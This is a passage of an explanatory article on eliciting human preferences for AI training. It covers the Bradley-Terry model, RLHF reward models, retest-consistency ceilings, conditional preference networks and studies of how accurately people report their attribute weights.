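# How accurately people report their own preferences, and what this means for collecting human values to train AI

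## Stating preferences and inferring them from choices

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what a person wants in enough detail that a computer system, an institution or another person can act on it. Market researchers use it to forecast sales, health economists use it to set priorities for treatment, and AI developers use it to train language models to give answers that people like. A preference that the person describes is called a stated (or self-reported) preference, and one that a researcher works out from the person's choices between options is called an inferred preference. If the two disagree, someone has to decide which to rely on.

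Suppose a woman wants a single line when she asks an AI assistant for a fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol, but several paragraphs with examples when she asks it to teach her something, such as how distillation works. This is a conditional preference, meaning a preference over one feature (length) that depends on the value of another (the kind of request). Computer scientists represent such dependencies with a conditional preference network, or CP-net, which is a graph with tables attached. Any system that serves her needs some sort of preference model, which is a formal description of her preferences that can be used to predict her choices.

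The quickest way to learn a user's preference is to ask her. She might write, "Short answers to factual questions, long ones when I ask you to teach me." This says when each length applies, but some cases remain unclear, since "Why is the sky blue?" could be either kind of request. It also may not be the rule she follows in practice. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson famously doubted that people have much access to what drives their choices. People can also state their preferences as numbers by giving each feature an attribute weight, which is a number for how much that feature counts in their choices. In *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), people connected with a food charity each gave points to factors such as travel time and neighbourhood poverty. Under each participant's resulting rule, the organisation with the most points would receive the donation.

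The other way is to show her pairs of answers to the same request and ask which answer in each pair is better. Each judgment is a pairwise comparison. The participants in the food study also made 40 to 50 of these comparisons in a one-hour session, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices.

A model fitted to someone's choices can miss a preference that depends on the kind of request. Say the woman judges 40 pairs of answers, 20 for factual questions and 20 for requests for teaching, and always picks the short answer for the former and the long one for the latter. If the model has a single weight for length, these choices cancel out and its best estimate of that weight is zero. It then predicts a coin toss on every pair, as if she did not care about length, although she cares about it every time. Adding a term for length multiplied by the kind of request fixes this, but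 somebody has to think of adding it, or else use a model flexible enough to find the dependence in the data.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places it in a line of paired-comparison models that runs from Thurstone in 1927 through Bradley and Terry in 1952 to present-day language models. Every option has a score r, and the probability that a person chooses A over B is

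P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the formula from a simpler one, in which each option has a positive strength p and A is chosen over B with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). The score is the logarithm of the strength. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

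The scores can be calculated from weights on each option's features. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and fitted a weight for each feature of the patients, such as the decades of life a transplant would add or the number of drinks a day before diagnosis. In an invented example, a participant's weights are 0.8 per decade gained and −0.3 per daily drink. A patient who would gain one more decade but drank two more drinks a day scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 higher than the other, and the model predicts a 55% chance that the participant will choose that patient.

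The model is fitted by finding the scores or weights that make the observed choices most probable. A computer does this by minimising the total penalty across all choices, where the penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen option scored 2 points higher than the alternative and 2.13 if it scored 2 points lower, so confident errors add the most to the total.

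*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), a single number sums up everything good about an option, only the difference between the scores counts, and it does not matter which annotator made which comparison. It adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions. Pooling different people's comparisons easily violates the last one. If the woman's comparisons are combined with those of a man who wants long answers to everything, the fitted scores match neither person's preferences.

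The formula also has difficulty interpreting inconsistent choices. If a person picks A over B half the time, it gives A and B equal scores. This correctly describes someone torn between two good options, but the formula gives the same result for someone who has no view and answers at random. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that much human feedback may not reflect genuine preferences, points out that models of this family cannot distinguish the two cases.

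### From comparisons to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main use of these comparisons in AI. Lambert describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, as three steps. First, developers train a language model on example answers so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text. Second, they show annotators (people who compare or rate AI responses to produce training data) pairs of responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that gives a prompt and response a single number, the Bradley–Terry score. Third, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The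 algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model is only a proxy and too much optimisation against it produces answers that score well without being good. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and about 31,000 for the last step.

A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so in principle it can learn the woman's rule by scoring longer responses higher after one kind of request and lower after another. Whether it does depends on what the annotators preferred and how consistently they preferred it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the method assumes that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining annotators' answers recovers the true signal where they disagree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly cautions that comparisons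 of responses are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, since people make them under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which also includes tasks with checkable answers. Developers also train models on written principles and on rubrics (lists of criteria for grading a response), so they use stated preferences as well as inferred ones.

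### Four meanings of "accurate"

Studies of a preference model's accuracy may measure any of four things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Some studies compare the weights people say they give to attributes with weights fitted to their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or between films, each with nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had put on each attribute. The researchers fitted weights to each participant's choices and correlated them with the weights that participant reported. A high correlation means that the person's account of their choices matches the statistical one. But the fitted weights are also estimates, and they depend on how the researcher assumes people decide. Morris and colleagues note that studies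 in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds the results, although many people use shortcuts. A mismatch in such a study may therefore result from an incorrect model rather than poor self-knowledge.

Held-out accuracy is the share of a person's new choices, not used to build the model, that the model predicts correctly. It can be used to test both stated preferences and preferences inferred from choices. Lee and colleagues asked participants for 50 fresh comparisons and used them to test both the model fitted to each person's earlier choices and the scoring rule that the person had written. The result depends heavily on which questions are in the test. If 90 of 100 test pairs concern factual questions, a model that always predicts the short answer scores 90% on the woman's choices while getting every request for teaching wrong. Held-out accuracy also counts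 a correctly predicted mistake as a success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident tone even when the answer is false. A model that learns this habit will predict that labeller well.

This kind of accuracy also ignores the probability the model gave each option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging reward models by their calibration and the behaviour that training on them produces, as well as by held-out accuracy. When a calibrated model gives options a 73% chance of being chosen, people choose them about 73% of the time.

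Retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again, and it can be measured without a model. Boerstler and colleagues repeated six of their kidney questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, swapping the positions of the patients and the order of the features so that participants would be less likely to recognise the questions. Low consistency is a reason to doubt any conclusion drawn from a single answer. But people can answer consistently and still misunderstand the question. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant something else, and her ratings can be perfectly stable. A considered change of mind also counts as an error in retesting.

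Finally, researchers can show people the model and ask whether it represents them. Lee and colleagues drew each participant's two models as graphs labeled Model X and Model Y, went through every test comparison on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant, and asked which model better represented the participant's thinking. They revealed which model was which only afterwards. Endorsement is the only one of the four measures that lets people disown their choices. But it is also a self-report, so doubts about introspection apply to it too, and people may endorse a graph because it is clear.

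None of these settles what a person really prefers, because there is no independent record to check the answers against. Sometimes a person may have no preference until somebody asks. Psychologists call a preference constructed when the person forms it while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues take four signs of a genuine preference from survey research: it is stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person chooses, and fits with the person's related attitudes. The signs need to be weighed together, since a real preference may lack one of them.

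The right choice also depends on what the model is for. Suppose the woman picks the short answer when she is tired in the evening, even when she has asked to be taught something. A model fitted to her choices that includes the time of day will predict them better than her own rule does. She may still endorse the rule after seeing both, because she is trying to learn chemistry. A company forecasting her clicks should use the fitted model, but an assistant that is supposed to help her learn has a good reason to use her rule.

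### The limit that inconsistency sets

People who waver put a ceiling on how well any model can predict them, and one can calculate it from retest data. Take a question with two possible answers, and let q be the probability that a person gives her usual answer, so that q lies between 0.5 and 1. Ask her twice, and suppose that the second answer does not depend on the first. Both answers are the usual one with probability q × q, and both are the unusual one with probability (1 − q) × (1 − q). The chance that the two answers agree is therefore

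agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q, the probability of the usual answer, gives q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))/2. If two answers agree 82% of the time, q is 0.9. A model that predicts one answer per question does best by always predicting the usual answer, which is right with probability q, so its expected accuracy can't exceed 90% in this case.

| Two answers agree | Usual answer given (q), which is also the highest expected accuracy |
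|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90.5% | 95% |
| 82% | 90% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that q is the same for every question, which is rarely true. People answer easy questions more consistently than close ones. If the woman is perfectly consistent on 64% of the questions and tosses a coin on the other 36%, her answers again agree 82% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is only 82%. Other mixtures fall in between, so 82% agreement means the best possible accuracy is from 82% to 90%.

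Memory also distorts the estimate. If someone remembers her first answer and repeats it, she seems more consistent than she is, and the formula sets the ceiling too high. A model can also exceed the ceiling if it has information about the occasion. For example, if the woman's lapses all happen in the evening, a model that uses the time of day can predict them, because it can give different answers to the same question at different times.

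Studies measure consistency in different ways that are easy to confuse. Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of repetitions on which a participant gave their more frequent answer, which is an estimate of q. A participant who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 is therefore 80% stable, although two of their answers picked at random would agree only about two thirds of the time. The measure also overstates consistency when there are few repetitions. People who answered ten repetitions by tossing a coin would average 62% stability, because one answer would usually come up more often by chance.

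*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, instead measures how closely each person's answers agree across two occasions, and the average is 81.72%. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), language models given a person's earlier answers predicted her other answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of that retest figure. Dividing by the retest figure is a common and fair way to allow for human inconsistency, but the resulting ratio can exceed 100%. If people give their more likely answer to every two-way question 90% of the time, a perfect model would be right 90% of the time, while people's answers on two occasions would agree 82% of the time, giving a ratio of 110%. This calculation does not carry over directly to the dataset, which also includes numerical questions scored by closeness. The ratio can still exceed 100%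 there, because a well-chosen fixed guess is on average at least as close to a person's next answer as her previous answer was.

Disagreement between people sets a second ceiling on how well a model can predict many people at once. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) estimates such a "noise ceiling" for judgments of how similar faces look. Each model made the same prediction for all participants who saw the same faces, but the participants' judgments differed. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons has the same limit. If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B and each always gives the same answer, a model that makes one prediction for everyone can match at most 70% of the labels. If each annotator gives their usual answer only 90% of the time, the maximum falls to 66%.

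## Conditional preference networks

A CP-net represents each feature of the options as a node in a graph. If a diner's preference between wines depends on her main course, an arrow runs from main course to wine, and main course is called a parent of wine. Each feature has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values, and each row ranks the feature's own values. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard definition. There, the user supplies the whole network by naming each feature's parents and then filling in the rows.

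Each row applies all else equal, so it compares options that differ only in the feature concerned. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Hansson, a philosopher who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table was better than a square one that was otherwise much the same, not that any round table was better than any square one, whatever the wood or the price.

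### The dinner example

A diner prefers fish to meat. She prefers white wine with fish and red wine with meat. Her network has two features, the main course and the wine, and one arrow from the main course to the wine.

| Feature | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | fish over meat |
| Wine | main course | with fish, white over red; with meat, red over white |

An improving flip changes one feature to a value that the tables rank higher and leaves the rest alone. Starting from meat with white wine, the diner can change the wine to red, because she prefers red with meat. She can then change the meat to fish, because she prefers fish whatever the wine. Finally she can change the wine to white, because the main course is now fish. One option dominates another if a chain of improving flips leads up to it from the other. Here a single chain passes through all four meals,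 which gives the order

fish-white > fish-red > meat-red > meat-white

Boutilier and colleagues derive the same order for a choice between fish soup and vegetable soup, and find it somewhat surprising that so little information is enough to rank every option. Fish with the wrong wine ranks above meat with the right wine, although the diner never said that the main course matters more than the wine. This follows because "fish over meat", all else equal, applies whether the wine is red or white.

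Someone may say "I prefer fish" and still order the steak if red is the only wine. The network above misdescribes that person. Their preference between main courses depends on the wine, and their preference between wines depends on the main course, so the arrows in their network form a cycle. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a network without cycles is always consistent, meaning at least one ranking satisfies all its tables. Networks with cycles may be inconsistent, and most research leaves them out.

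Many networks leave some pairs undecided. Suppose the diner also prefers cake to ice cream, whatever else she eats. The eight possible meals now form 28 pairs, and the network decides 22 of them. One of the other six is fish with white wine and ice cream against meat with red wine and cake. The rules don't determine whether a better dessert makes up for a worse main course. Finding the best available meal is still easy. A program goes through the features in order, parents first, and picks the preferred available value of each. If the restaurant has only red wine, the program picks fish and then cake.

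A person writing a network can also contradict herself by claiming to be indifferent. The woman in the earlier example wants short answers to factual questions and long answers when she asks to be taught. She has no preference between the two kinds of request, so she might enter "indifferent" in that table. This would mean that, all else equal, a short factual answer is exactly as good as a short lesson, and a long factual answer is exactly as good as a long lesson. But she prefers a short factual answer to a long one, and a long lesson to a short one. The short factual answer would then be better than the long factual answer, and so better than the short lesson, which is supposed to be equally good. Boutilier and colleagues describe the general form of this problem. The woman can avoid it by leaving the row blank, because she then makes no claim about how the two kinds of request compare.

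### Why additive weights fail

An additive model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. In the dinner example, let f be the weight on fish and w the weight on white wine, with meat and red wine counting as zero. The diner prefers fish-white to fish-red, so f + w must exceed f, which means w must be positive. She also prefers meat-red to meat-white, so w must be negative. No value of w meets both conditions.

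As with answer length and the kind of request, adding a term for the combination solves the problem. With 1 point for fish, −1 for white wine and a bonus of 2 for having both, the four meals score 2, 1, 0 and −1, from the diner's favorite to least favorite. Without that term, weights of 2 for fish and 1 for white wine still correctly predict five of the six comparisons, all except the one between the two meat meals.

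Terms for pairs of features are not always enough. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of someone dressing for an evening out in a jacket and trousers that can each be black or white. She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they differ. Suppose the advantage of the red shirt is a, plus b if the jacket is black, plus c if the trousers are black. She prefers red when both are white and when both are black, so a and a + b + c are positive, and they add up to 2a + b + c. She prefers white when only one is black, so a + b and a + c are negative, but they also add up to 2a + b + c, which can't be both positive and negative. To represent her preference, an analyst has to add a term for all three garments together. With ten features, there would be 45 pairs and 120 triples to consider, whereas the wearer can describe her rule in a table with four rows,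 one for each combination of jacket and trousers.

### The cost of each route

Ten features with two values each make 1,024 options, which form 523,776 pairs. The pairs that differ in a single feature are the easiest to judge, but even those would require 5,120 questions, too many for anyone to answer.

A network is much smaller if the person's preferences are simple, meaning that each feature depends on few others. With no dependencies, ten features need only ten rows. If each feature can have up to two parents, the maximum is 35 rows. In a network without cycles, the features can be ordered so that parents come first. The first feature then has no parents and needs one row, the second has at most one parent and needs at most two rows, and the remaining eight need at most four rows each (1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35). The maximum rises to 63 rows with up to three parents per feature, and to 1,023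 with no limit on parents.

Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, reach the same figure of 35 by studying how hard these networks are to learn. They show that for n features with at most k parents each, at least (n − k)2^k + 2^k − 1 single-feature comparisons have answers that can vary independently. With 35 such comparisons, knowing a person's answers to 34 would not reveal the last. A questionnaire that uses only yes-or-no comparisons therefore needs at least 35 answers in the worst case, as many as there are rows to write.

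But the row count doesn't include the work of deciding which features depend on which. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010, *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*) point out that filling in the tables would be simple if the graph of these dependencies were known in advance, but it generally isn't. Online shops may describe products with thousands of features, only a few of which matter to a given customer.

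### The dispute over writing a network down

*Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search* (Allen, Siler and Goldsmith, 2017) describes a disagreement between two fields. Computer scientists often assumed that a user could easily write down her own CP-net once someone had explained CP-nets to her. Boutilier and colleagues, for instance, describe software in which a multimedia document's author enters a network of preferences about how to display it. In their example, whether a physician prefers to show or hide certain scans and notes depends on what else is on the screen. They considered all-else-equal statements natural for users of all types, and noted that an online buyer's guide already asked its customers for them.

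Allen and colleagues cite psychologists who doubted that people could introspect in this way. These psychologists found that people's reported preferences often conflict with their choices, and that thinking about the reasons for a preference often leaves people less satisfied with what they choose. Even so, people shown a set of options often seem to know which they want, although they cannot explain why. Allen and colleagues take this as a reason to learn networks from choices.

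These findings are evidence against self-report in general, but they do not show whether people can report conditional rules. Studies of stated weights test whether a person knows, for example, how much price matters to her. She might misjudge that and still know that she wants red wine with meat. She might also know that rule but not notice that her taste in wine changes in summer. A network written from her reports can therefore contain correct rows but lack the arrow from season to wine.

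### Learning from choices already made

If people can't write down their networks, a program might infer them from past choices by searching for a network that fits a given set of comparisons. Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows manageably with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The difficulty arises even when preferences about one feature don't depend on the others. Suppose someone chose fish with white wine and cake over meat with red wine and ice cream. On a strict criterion, the network must imply this choice, so she must prefer fish to meat, white wine to red, and cake to ice cream. Each choice then settles her preference on every feature that differs between the options, and the computation is easy. On a looser criterion, the network must only avoid contradicting the choice. She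 must then have at least one of those three preferences, but we can't tell which from this choice alone. Satisfying hundreds of such conditions at once is the Boolean satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

*The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (Lang and Mengin, 2009) analysed three criteria of fit for networks without dependencies. As Allen and colleagues report, the problem is NP-hard under the loose criterion just described. It is also NP-hard if a single ranking must satisfy both the network and all the comparisons. The looser criteria are more realistic because people accept a worse dessert to get a better main course, and a network that must imply every choice cannot allow such trade-offs.

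Dependencies make learning harder still. In *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) proved that learning these networks is intractable in general, even under several simplifying assumptions. According to Alanazi and colleagues, this result applies once features may have two parents, even if the options in each comparison differ in at most two features. But if the options in every comparison differ in only one feature, the algorithm of Dimopoulos and colleagues can efficiently learn a network that will probably predict most new comparisons of the same kind. Such comparisons are rare in everyday life. Dishes on a menu, for example, usually differ in several ways at once.

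Predicting choices from a finished network can also be hard. To compare two arbitrary options, a program has to search for a chain of improving flips from one to the other, and the chain may change the same feature several times. This search is intractable for CP-nets in general, but takes time proportional to the number of features when each feature has two values and at most one parent. Allen and colleagues therefore restrict their method to these tree-structured networks, which can't represent a shirt preference that depends on both jacket and trousers.

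### Asking chosen questions

A program that can choose its own questions does much better. Koriche and Zanuttini study a learner that keeps a provisional network and receives a counterexample whenever the network is wrong. In practice, it could watch the person until she makes a choice that the network did not predict. They prove that counterexamples alone are not enough to identify a network efficiently. Suppose the person's preference over one feature reverses only when ten particular features, out of 1,023 others, all take certain values. There are more than 10^23 possible sets of ten, and in an unlucky series, each counterexample may rule out only a tiny fraction of them.

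Letting the learner construct the pairs it asks about removes this obstacle. Koriche and Zanuttini illustrate their algorithm with a household robot that lays out Susan's evening clothes. One evening she wears a black jacket and black trousers but swaps the white shirt for a red one, so the robot records that she prefers red shirts. With the black trousers in the wash before the next event, the robot lays out white trousers and a red shirt, and she changes the shirt to white. Her preference must depend on something that differed between the two occasions. The trousers differed, and her hat, coat and shoes may have too.

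To find which feature changed her preference, the robot describes an outfit that takes the first half of its features from one occasion and the rest from the other, and asks which shirt she would want with it. Her answer shows which half contains a feature that matters, and the robot divides that half again. After two questions, it identifies the trousers. Its rule is now a red shirt with black trousers and a white shirt with white trousers. It will learn from later corrections that the jacket matters too.

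Each search of this kind finds one arrow and needs at most log₂ n questions, rounded up, where n is the number of features. A network with ten features and at most two parents per feature has up to 17 arrows, so the algorithm needs at most 17 × 4 = 68 questions. It also needs up to 52 corrections, at most one for each row and one for each arrow. With 1,000 features, of which the same ten matter, the maximum rises only to 170 questions. Every question is about two options that differ in one feature, which people find easiest to compare. Alanazi and colleagues show that a learner can use questions alone, without corrections, but the number of questions then grows much faster with the number of irrelevant features.

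Koriche and Zanuttini assume that every answer is correct, and wrong answers can easily make the search fail. If Susan answers each question correctly 90% of the time, she has a 66% chance of getting all four answers in one search right, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all 68 right. Alanazi and colleagues adapt their own algorithm for tree-structured networks to tolerate some wrong or missing answers, under assumptions about how many there can be.

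### Noisy choices

People's real answers about their preferences are noisy. Allen and colleagues cite a study by Kamishima and Akaho, who asked consumers to rank ten kinds of sushi and later to score each kind. In 68% of cases, the scores implied a different order from the ranking the same person had given minutes earlier. One reversed pair among the ten items is enough to count as a disagreement, so even fairly consistent answers can produce a figure this high. If each of the nine neighbouring pairs had an independent 88% chance of staying in order, the whole ranking would stay the same only about 32% of the time. The figure compares two kinds of self-report, so it shows how unstable such reports are, but not which kind is closer to what people eat.

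Allen and colleagues give several reasons why a customer's choices may be inconsistent. She may press the wrong button, pick a meal that a guest will also enjoy, want variety, or have changed her tastes since the earlier choices. When she chooses with a guest in mind, she may be following a conditional preference perfectly, but her choices will look like noise if the model has no feature for whether she is eating alone.

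The program WALK-CP-NET searches for the tree-structured network that best fits a set of noisy comparisons. A network's score is its average over the comparisons, with 1 point for each one it implies, -1 for each one it contradicts and 0 for each one it leaves undecided. There are about 2.4 trillion tree-structured networks on ten features, so the program can't try them all. It starts from a random one and repeatedly makes a small change, such as moving an arrow or reversing a table. Usually it picks the change that gives the highest score, but 30% of the time it picks one at random to avoid getting stuck. After three steps without progress, it starts again from another random network, up to ten times.

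The researchers tested the program on simulated people. They generated random networks with 10, 15 or 20 features, drew 100 comparisons from each, and corrupted 4%, 8% or 16% of them on average. The learned networks implied only a modest share of the comparisons, though on average at least 75% as many as the original networks did. They usually contradicted fewer comparisons than the originals, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. A network can avoid contradictions by leaving pairs undecided, and one that fits corrupted data better than the true network has probably fitted some of the errors. The researchers also scored the networks on the same comparisons used to build them, so the test does not show how well the networks would predict new choices. Finally, the simulated people had tree-structured preferences, which real people may not have.

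### Studies with people

In *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, da Silva Neves and Kaci ran an experiment with nearly the same dinner example. Thirty psychology students in Toulouse imagined being in a restaurant and ranked eight menus, each combining fish or meat, white or red wine, and cake or ice cream. They then compared all 28 pairs of menus and the two options for each feature on its own. From these answers, the researchers derived three to seven rules for each student, such as "with red wine, meat over fish". They wanted to know which interpretation of these rules best matched the student's own ranking.

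Under the all-else-equal reading, "fish over meat" means that each fish menu is preferred to the meat menu with the same wine and dessert. Under a "strong" reading, every fish menu is preferred to every meat menu. An "optimistic" reading requires only that some fish menu is preferred to all the meat menus, and a "pessimistic" reading requires only that some meat menu is worse than all the fish menus. The researchers found that a student's rules contradicted one another in 36.6% of cases under the all-else-equal reading and 10% under the strong reading, but never under the other two. They concluded that the optimistic and pessimistic readings were psychologically more plausible.

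The first two figures are hard to reconcile. Someone who prefers every fish menu to every meat menu must also prefer each fish menu to the otherwise identical meat menu. Any ranking that satisfies the strong reading therefore satisfies the all-else-equal one, so the all-else-equal reading can't fail more often on the same set of rules. The 36.6% must partly result from how the study derived or processed the rules, which makes it weak evidence against CP-nets.

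The other measures gave mixed results. On average, the all-else-equal reading placed a student's favourite menu 1.5 levels away from its true position, compared with 0.55 for the optimistic reading. Over all the menus that students ranked, the average errors were nearly equal, at 2.44 levels for the all-else-equal reading and 2.53 for the optimistic reading. The students did not write the rules, so the experiment did not test how accurately people can state them.

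Armengol and Puyol-Gruart (2015), in *A Simple Experiment to Guide the Design of a Preference Model*, gave five volunteers lists of actors, actresses, directors and film genres and asked them to write freely about their preferences. Much of what the volunteers wrote was conditional. One wrote that thrillers are much better when they star Cary Grant or Sean Connery, and that films by certain directors, including Hitchcock, are much better with Grace Kelly in the main role. The same volunteer wrote that Woody Allen is a good director "most of the time". The researchers left this statement out of their first analysis because they could not tell which films it covered.

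The researchers translated the statements into formal rules about 33 films, using the strong reading, and found a contradiction. The rule about Grace Kelly ranked *To Catch a Thief* above two Hitchcock thrillers with Cary Grant, while the rule about thrillers ranked it below them. The contradiction came from an error in the researchers' list of films, which named James Stewart as the star of *To Catch a Thief* instead of Cary Grant. With the correct cast, the two rules agree.

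They also mistranslated another statement. The volunteer preferred comedies or musicals to thrillers or adventures, but the formal rule put comedies and thrillers above adventures and musicals. A correct translation would have produced a different contradiction, because the volunteer also preferred a thriller with Michael Caine to a musical with Gene Kelly. A human reader would see this as an exception to a general preference, but under the strong reading, which allows no exceptions, the two statements are incompatible. Someone writing a CP-net could include the exception by making the genre preference depend on the actor, but they would have to think of it while drawing the graph.

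Armengol and Puyol-Gruart then tried a simpler method that gives a film points for each preference it satisfies. They showed the resulting order to a second volunteer, who agreed with the top five films but would have swapped two of them. The result is encouraging for stated preferences, but it rests on one person's approval of a list, and the method was not a CP-net.

Other work focuses on the algorithms or on how to run better experiments. Michael and Papageorgiou, in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, present the first empirical study of an algorithm for learning CP-nets, the one that Dimopoulos and colleagues had proposed. They study how well a program can recover a network from comparisons, not whether a person can write one. Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, argue that predicting past choices is not enough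 to validate a preference model and that researchers need controlled experiments with people. They design an experiment to test whether people's preferences are consistent with a given model, and use it to show the statistical, psychological and ethical obstacles. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) proposes a compromise in which a program learns a model from someone's behaviour, shows it to her as a diagram and revises it in response to her comments. She would then only have to recognise mistakes in her network, which may be easier than writing it from scratch.

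None of these studies had people write a CP-net and then tested it against their choices, so whether people can write one accurately has not been tested directly. In a direct test, each person would write a network, make a fresh set of choices, and repeat some of them so that researchers could measure consistency. The choices would need to include many pairs like the two meat meals, where a conditional rule and a set of additive weights give different predictions. Researchers could then compare the written network with one learned from the person's earlier choices to see whether mistakes come from incorrect rows or missing arrows.

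## Self-reported attribute weights in choices of homes, films and schools

Much of the doubt about self-reported preferences goes back to Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people usually cannot observe the mental processes behind their choices. They argued that people instead explain a choice by applying a theory about why people choose such things, much as a bystander would, and that the explanation is correct only if the theory happens to fit that choice.

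In a well-known experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position when they explained their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

The shoppers overlooked the effect of position on their choices as a group. But the stockings were identical, so the shoppers had nothing to prefer, and the experiment doesn't show that people misjudge the preferences they do have. It also can't show which shoppers were wrong, because some who took the rightmost pair would have taken it wherever it was placed.

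Asking for reasons can also change what people prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams and asked some of them to write down why they liked or disliked each one. Those students' ratings matched expert tasters' ratings less closely than the other students' ratings did. Writing down reasons evidently changed the ratings, though not necessarily for the worse, since the students may not have shared the experts' tastes. Researchers who ask people to explain their preferences before choosing may therefore record preferences that those people would not otherwise have acted on.

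Neither experiment measured whether people know how much weight they give each feature of an option, but *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) describes earlier research that did. Participants judged many options, often more than 100, and then stated how heavily they had weighted each piece of information. The researchers compared these statements with weights estimated by linear regression. Morris and colleagues call the results mixed and note that most studies used small groups of undergraduates whose choices had no consequences.

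### Fitting weights and shortcuts to 100 choices

Morris and colleagues revisited the question with larger samples and models that allow for shortcuts. They recruited 300 people in the United States for each of three experiments. In two, the 100 choices were between invented homes to rent, which differed in features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, they were between real films, with viewers' ratings of qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. Each participant later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, so the film choices had a small consequence.

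After the choices, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them, from not at all to completely decisive. They also said whether more of each attribute made an option better or worse. Finally, they read descriptions of three common shortcuts and rated how well each described what they had done:

- choosing on a single attribute and ignoring the rest
- giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about
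- noting which option was better on each attribute, but not by how much.

These shortcuts can lead to different choices even when the weights are the same. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.8 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.4. On a scale from 0 to 1, Home A scores 0.6 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while Home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If she multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, A gets 0.56 and B gets 0.76, so she takes B. She also takes B if she counts both attributes equally. But she takes A if she looks only at size, or if she gives the full weight of each attribute to whichever home is better on it, since A then gets 0.8 for size and B gets 0.4 for its kitchen.

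Over 100 choices, such differences show which method a person is probably using. The shortcuts combine into five methods, and weighing everything is a sixth. For each participant, the researchers estimated the weights under each method and the probability that the participant had used it. They then averaged the weights across methods, counting the more probable methods more heavily. On simulated people, this procedure identified the right shortcuts in at least 80% of cases and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only 40% of the real participants weighed everything, although the earlier research had assumed everyone did.

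### How closely the reports matched

The main measure of accuracy was the correlation between each participant's reported and fitted weights. An invented example with one participant and four attributes shows how it works.

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Garden | 0 | 0.2 |
| Traffic | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The fitted weights average 0.2 and the reported weights average 0.3. To find the correlation, subtract each average from the weights in its column, multiply the two results for each attribute, and add up the products:

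(0.6 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.3) + (−0.2 × −0.1) + (−0.6 × −0.5) = 0.56

The correlation is this total, 0.56, divided by the largest total that columns with this much spread could produce, which is the square root of the product of their sums of squares, √(0.80 × 0.44) = 0.593. The result is 0.56/0.593 = 0.94, where 1 would mean that plotting one set of weights against the other gives a rising straight line.

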